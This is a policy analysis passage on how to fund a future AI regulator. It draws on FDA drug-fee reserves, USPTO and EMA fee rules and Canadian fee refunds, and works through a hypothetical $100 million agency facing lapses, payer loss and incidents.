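An operating reserve is money that a regulator may keep from one year to the next to cover a shortfall. The FDA's drug programme measures its reserve in weeks. It calculates the value of a week by dividing most of the year's fee target by 52, which gave $29.1 million for fiscal 2026. The ten-week minimum was therefore $291.4 million and the 14-week maximum $408.0 million, according to FDA's *Five-Year Financial Plan*. Congress phased in the minimum, starting at eight weeks in 2023, to spare companies a sudden rise in fees.

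A reserve is useful in a funding lapse only if the agency may spend it without a new vote. Crouch (2025), in *Federal Government Shutdown (But not the USPTO)*, explains that the Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) could do so in October 2025 because Congress had appropriated the money in earlier years. The office had expected to start the fiscal year with $857 million, according to its *Budget Estimates, FY 2026*. That would cover about nine and a half weeks of planned spending, and the lapse lasted just over six weeks.

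The reserve kept the office open, but the office still laid off some of its staff on the first day of the lapse under a plan to reduce the workforce, according to Bloomberg Law's *Patent Office Lays Off Staff as Government Shutdown Begins* (2025).

The FDA's position is weaker because it can't accept a new year's fees during a lapse in appropriations, so its balance can only fall. At one point in the lapse that began in December 2018, it had about a month of fee money left, according to RAPS's *FDA has about one month of user fee funds left*. Leftover fees can also help when Congress is slow to renew the fee law. During one such delay, the agency put off layoff notices by about a month because it thought unspent fees might pay for a few more weeks of work (Pink Sheet's *US FDA User Fees*).

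A large reserve can reflect understaffing rather than good management. The FDA expected its drug-fee reserve to grow from $335.1 million to $522.4 million during fiscal 2026, enough for about 17 weeks of spending. It planned to collect $170 million more than it would spend, and to spend $62 million less on payroll than in the previous year. The agency had lost many staff in 2025, so part of the increase was money that would have paid reviewers it no longer employed.

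The FDA expected to lower its fees for 2027 because the forecast was above the maximum. The yearly programme fee did fall by 5.7%, even though the programme's base revenue rose by almost 6%, according to RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates*. The reserve rule is the most likely explanation for the lower fee.

Drug companies have tried to stop this from happening again. Under the proposed agreement for 2028 to 2032, the FDA would set aside unspent payroll money for reviewer staffing, as Eglovitch reported. That seems a sensible rule for any regulator that has trouble hiring.

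The companies also negotiated a smaller reserve. The maximum would fall from 14 weeks to 12 by fiscal 2030. Industry had expected the reduction to start a year earlier, according to minutes published by the FDA (2026). FDA officials warned that this could cause a large cut in fees followed by a rapid rise. For animal drugs, the maximum is already falling, from 22 weeks in fiscal 2025 to 16 in 2028, according to the FDA. There are good reasons to limit an agency's reserves, but the firms it reviews should not help decide how long it could operate without their payments.

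### A total that the payers don't negotiate

An AI law could have the legislature, or a body independent of both the regulator and the developers, set the regulator's total budget for three years at a time. A developer that disliked a ruling would then have few chances to lobby for a smaller budget. The EMA's rules are a partial precedent because they keep the decision away from the companies, but they set the amount of each fee rather than the agency's total budget.

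The EMA can recommend changes to its fees every three years, starting in January 2026 at the earliest, in a public report based on evidence about its costs. The European Commission decides whether to adopt them, and the European Parliament or the national governments then have two months to object. The Commission can also adjust the fees for inflation each year. The procedure has no equivalent of the FDA's negotiations with drug companies.

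The rules require the Commission to avoid both a deficit and a large surplus, but the agency's income still depends on how many applications it receives. An apportioned levy would remove that problem for AI, because officials would set the total before dividing it among companies. The bigger difficulty is that a total set for three years could soon be far too small. The EMA may report early after a public health emergency, a change in its legal duties or a significant change in its costs. An AI law would need a similar exception, for instance if the computing cost of a standard set of tests rose by a fifth.

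### Public money for standards and research

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy would bar AI companies from funding safety specifications. The limits on what drug fees may fund similarly keep industry money out of some work, but they don't guarantee that anyone else will pay for it.

The law sets a minimum for public spending only on drug reviews, and the FDA warns that it may cut other activities to meet that minimum when Congress doesn't cover inflation and compulsory pay rises. Fees can therefore shift public money within an agency from work that only taxpayers can fund to work that companies already support, even if the legislature never cuts the agency's total public funding.

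An AI law should reserve part of the regulator's public money for standards, research and the investigation of incidents, and let the levy pay for most reviews. If the regulator received $40 million of public money, for example, the law could reserve $25 million of it for those three purposes.

The law would also have to define this work carefully, or an AI regulator could meet its research minimum by spending money on office renovations. Since October 2023 the FDA has had to use public money for some building and furniture costs that fees used to cover, and Congress let that spending count towards the minimum for drug reviews.

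### An emergency account

During the COVID-19 pandemic, Congress gave the FDA supplemental funding on top of its yearly appropriation. In one of the agency's plans for a funding lapse, the US health department (HHS) listed this money and leftover fees among the sources that could keep 10,409 staff, or 57% of the total, at work.

This precedent shows that emergency money can have its own rules and outlast a yearly budget, but Congress had to vote for it after the emergency had begun. An AI agent that breaks into a hospital network could do most of its damage before a committee met. A standing account would hold the money in advance. The law could let the regulator's head draw on it after a serious incident, and require a report to the legislature within days and a refill from the next year's levy.

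Fees can make an emergency harder to pay for. The EMA's director can reduce or waive many fees for urgent public health reasons, but the agency then loses income when it is likely to be busiest. An AI regulator that relied on fees would have the same problem if it waived them to get an urgent security fix reviewed.

### Payment that doesn't depend on the answer

The simplest way to guard against companies buying a result is to collect the fee first. The EMA provides a service only after the company has paid in full, except in unusual circumstances, and can suspend work if a payment is late. A company therefore can't withhold its fee until it sees the decision, as banks often could with credit ratings.

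Canada's Service Fees Act of 2017 links fees to how quickly departments deliver services. It introduced service standards for departments that charge fees and required them to have a policy for refunding fees when they miss a standard, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada. Health Canada has applied its policy to applications received since April 2021. The Canada Border Services Agency pays these refunds before July 1 of the following fiscal year.

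The refund doesn't depend on whether the department approves the application, so it is compatible with a ban on paying for outcomes. It protects applicants from slow service, which is reasonable for a routine permit. It could do harm in AI reviews, because worrying models are the most likely to need extra tests. Suppose a regulator charged $5 million for a review and had to return a fifth of it if the review was late. A further round of tests that made the review late would cost the regulator $1 million, plus the cost of the tests. The FDA's experience with deadlines suggests this risk is worth avoiding. A legislature that wants refunds could limit them to delays caused by poor administration, and let staff pause the deadline when a result needs more investigation.

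### A $100 million agency under strain

Suppose an AI agency spends $100 million a year, or about $1.9 million a week. Congress provides $40 million, and the four invented firms from the levy example pay $60 million in proportion to their revenue. The agency does 20 reviews a year at $1.5 million each and charges nothing for them. It also has a $25 million reserve, enough for 13 weeks of spending, which it may use without a new vote. The reserve is full at the start of each event in the table.

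| Event | Effect on cash | Reserve afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week lapse, levy still available | −$4.6 million | $20.4 million |
| Six-week lapse, levy frozen too | −$11.5 million | $13.5 million |
| Reviews fall from 20 to 10 | +$15 million | $40 million |
| Largest payer leaves before paying | −$36 million | Nothing, and $11 million short |
| Incident that needs $20 million at once | −$20 million | $5 million |

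Another lapse in US government funding is a real possibility. Current funding runs out on December 11, and a lapse then would be the third of the year (Trapnell 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). The imaginary agency could easily get by on its reserve, which it could refill if Congress later paid its full $40 million for the year. But if the law required a new vote to use the reserve, the agency would have to close even though it held $25 million.

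This agency would save money after the same fall in reviews, while one that relied on review fees would be $35 million short. With a 14-week maximum on its reserve, it could keep about $26.9 million and would have to return $13.1 million. Congress and the developers should share the refund in proportion to what they paid, with $5.2 million going to taxpayers and $7.9 million to developers. A rise in reviews is the greater danger. If developers submitted 40 models, the extra cost would be $30 million, and the agency would use up its reserve and still be $5 million short.

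**Loss of the largest payer.** Firm A, the market leader, owes 60% of the levy. If it left, the reserve couldn't cover the missing $36 million for even one year, although the agency would save some money by no longer reviewing Firm A's models. From the following year, the other three firms would have to pay 2.5 times as much, or the agency would have to shrink. Collecting the levy before the year begins, as the EU does from online platforms, would help more than a larger reserve, because Firm A would already have paid for the year in which it left and officials would have months to divide the next levy among the remaining firms.

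After a serious incident, the agency can pay for the investigation, but the $5 million left would last less than three weeks if all other income stopped. If a six-week lapse followed, the agency would end it with $0.4 million with the levy still available, or $6.5 million short without it. A separate emergency account of $20 million would leave the reserve untouched, but another $20 million from developers and taxpayers would sit idle in most years. Neither fund would help much if the agency had no experts ready to start or no legal right to see the developer's records.

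A new agency also wouldn't have leftover money to start a reserve. Building a $25 million reserve over five years would add $5 million a year to its costs, and until the reserve was complete, the agency would be much more exposed than the table suggests.

### Cuts, raids and slow rules

Critics of mixed budgets worry that legislators will cut the public share as the levy grows. This could be easy if the law fixed the agency's total budget and made developers pay whatever Congress didn't. With a total of $100 million, Congress could cut its share from $40 million to $10 million without reducing the agency's budget. Developers would then pay $90 million instead of $60 million, and much of the money for standards and research would come from the firms that have to meet the standards.

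Legislators can reduce this temptation by fixing the levy's total separately. If Congress then cut $10 million, the agency would lose $10 million, and the reason would be clear to everybody. A stricter rule could limit the levy to $1.50 for each dollar of public money. The same cut would then reduce the levy by $15 million and cost the agency $25 million in total. That would make Congress more reluctant to cut, but it would do a lot of damage if Congress did so anyway. The first rule seems better for a new agency, because a similar threat led the FDA to overspend on drug reviews for years.

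Reserves also tempt politicians who need money for something else. The government kept about $1 billion of the patent office's fees, for example. A clear maximum on the reserve limits how much they can take, and a rule that returns any excess to the payers gives those payers a reason to defend the reserve. A later legislature can still change the law, however.

A carelessly worded law can also keep a regulator from spending money it has collected, even if no one raids the funds. Because of such wording, the FDA built up drug fees it could not spend in seven of the years between 1998 and 2009. An AI law should let the regulator spend all the levy money it lawfully collects.

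The last objection is that a system with this many rules will be hard to change. The EMA's experience supports this, since some of the rules that the EU replaced in 2025 dated from 1995. The EU responded by putting the principles in the main law and the amounts in annexes, which the Commission can amend without a full legislative process. An AI law could do the same with the levy total, the size of the reserve and the sum set aside for emergencies. Three years between reviews would be too long, though. AI companies' revenues change so fast that officials would probably need to recalculate each firm's share annually, even if they left the total alone.
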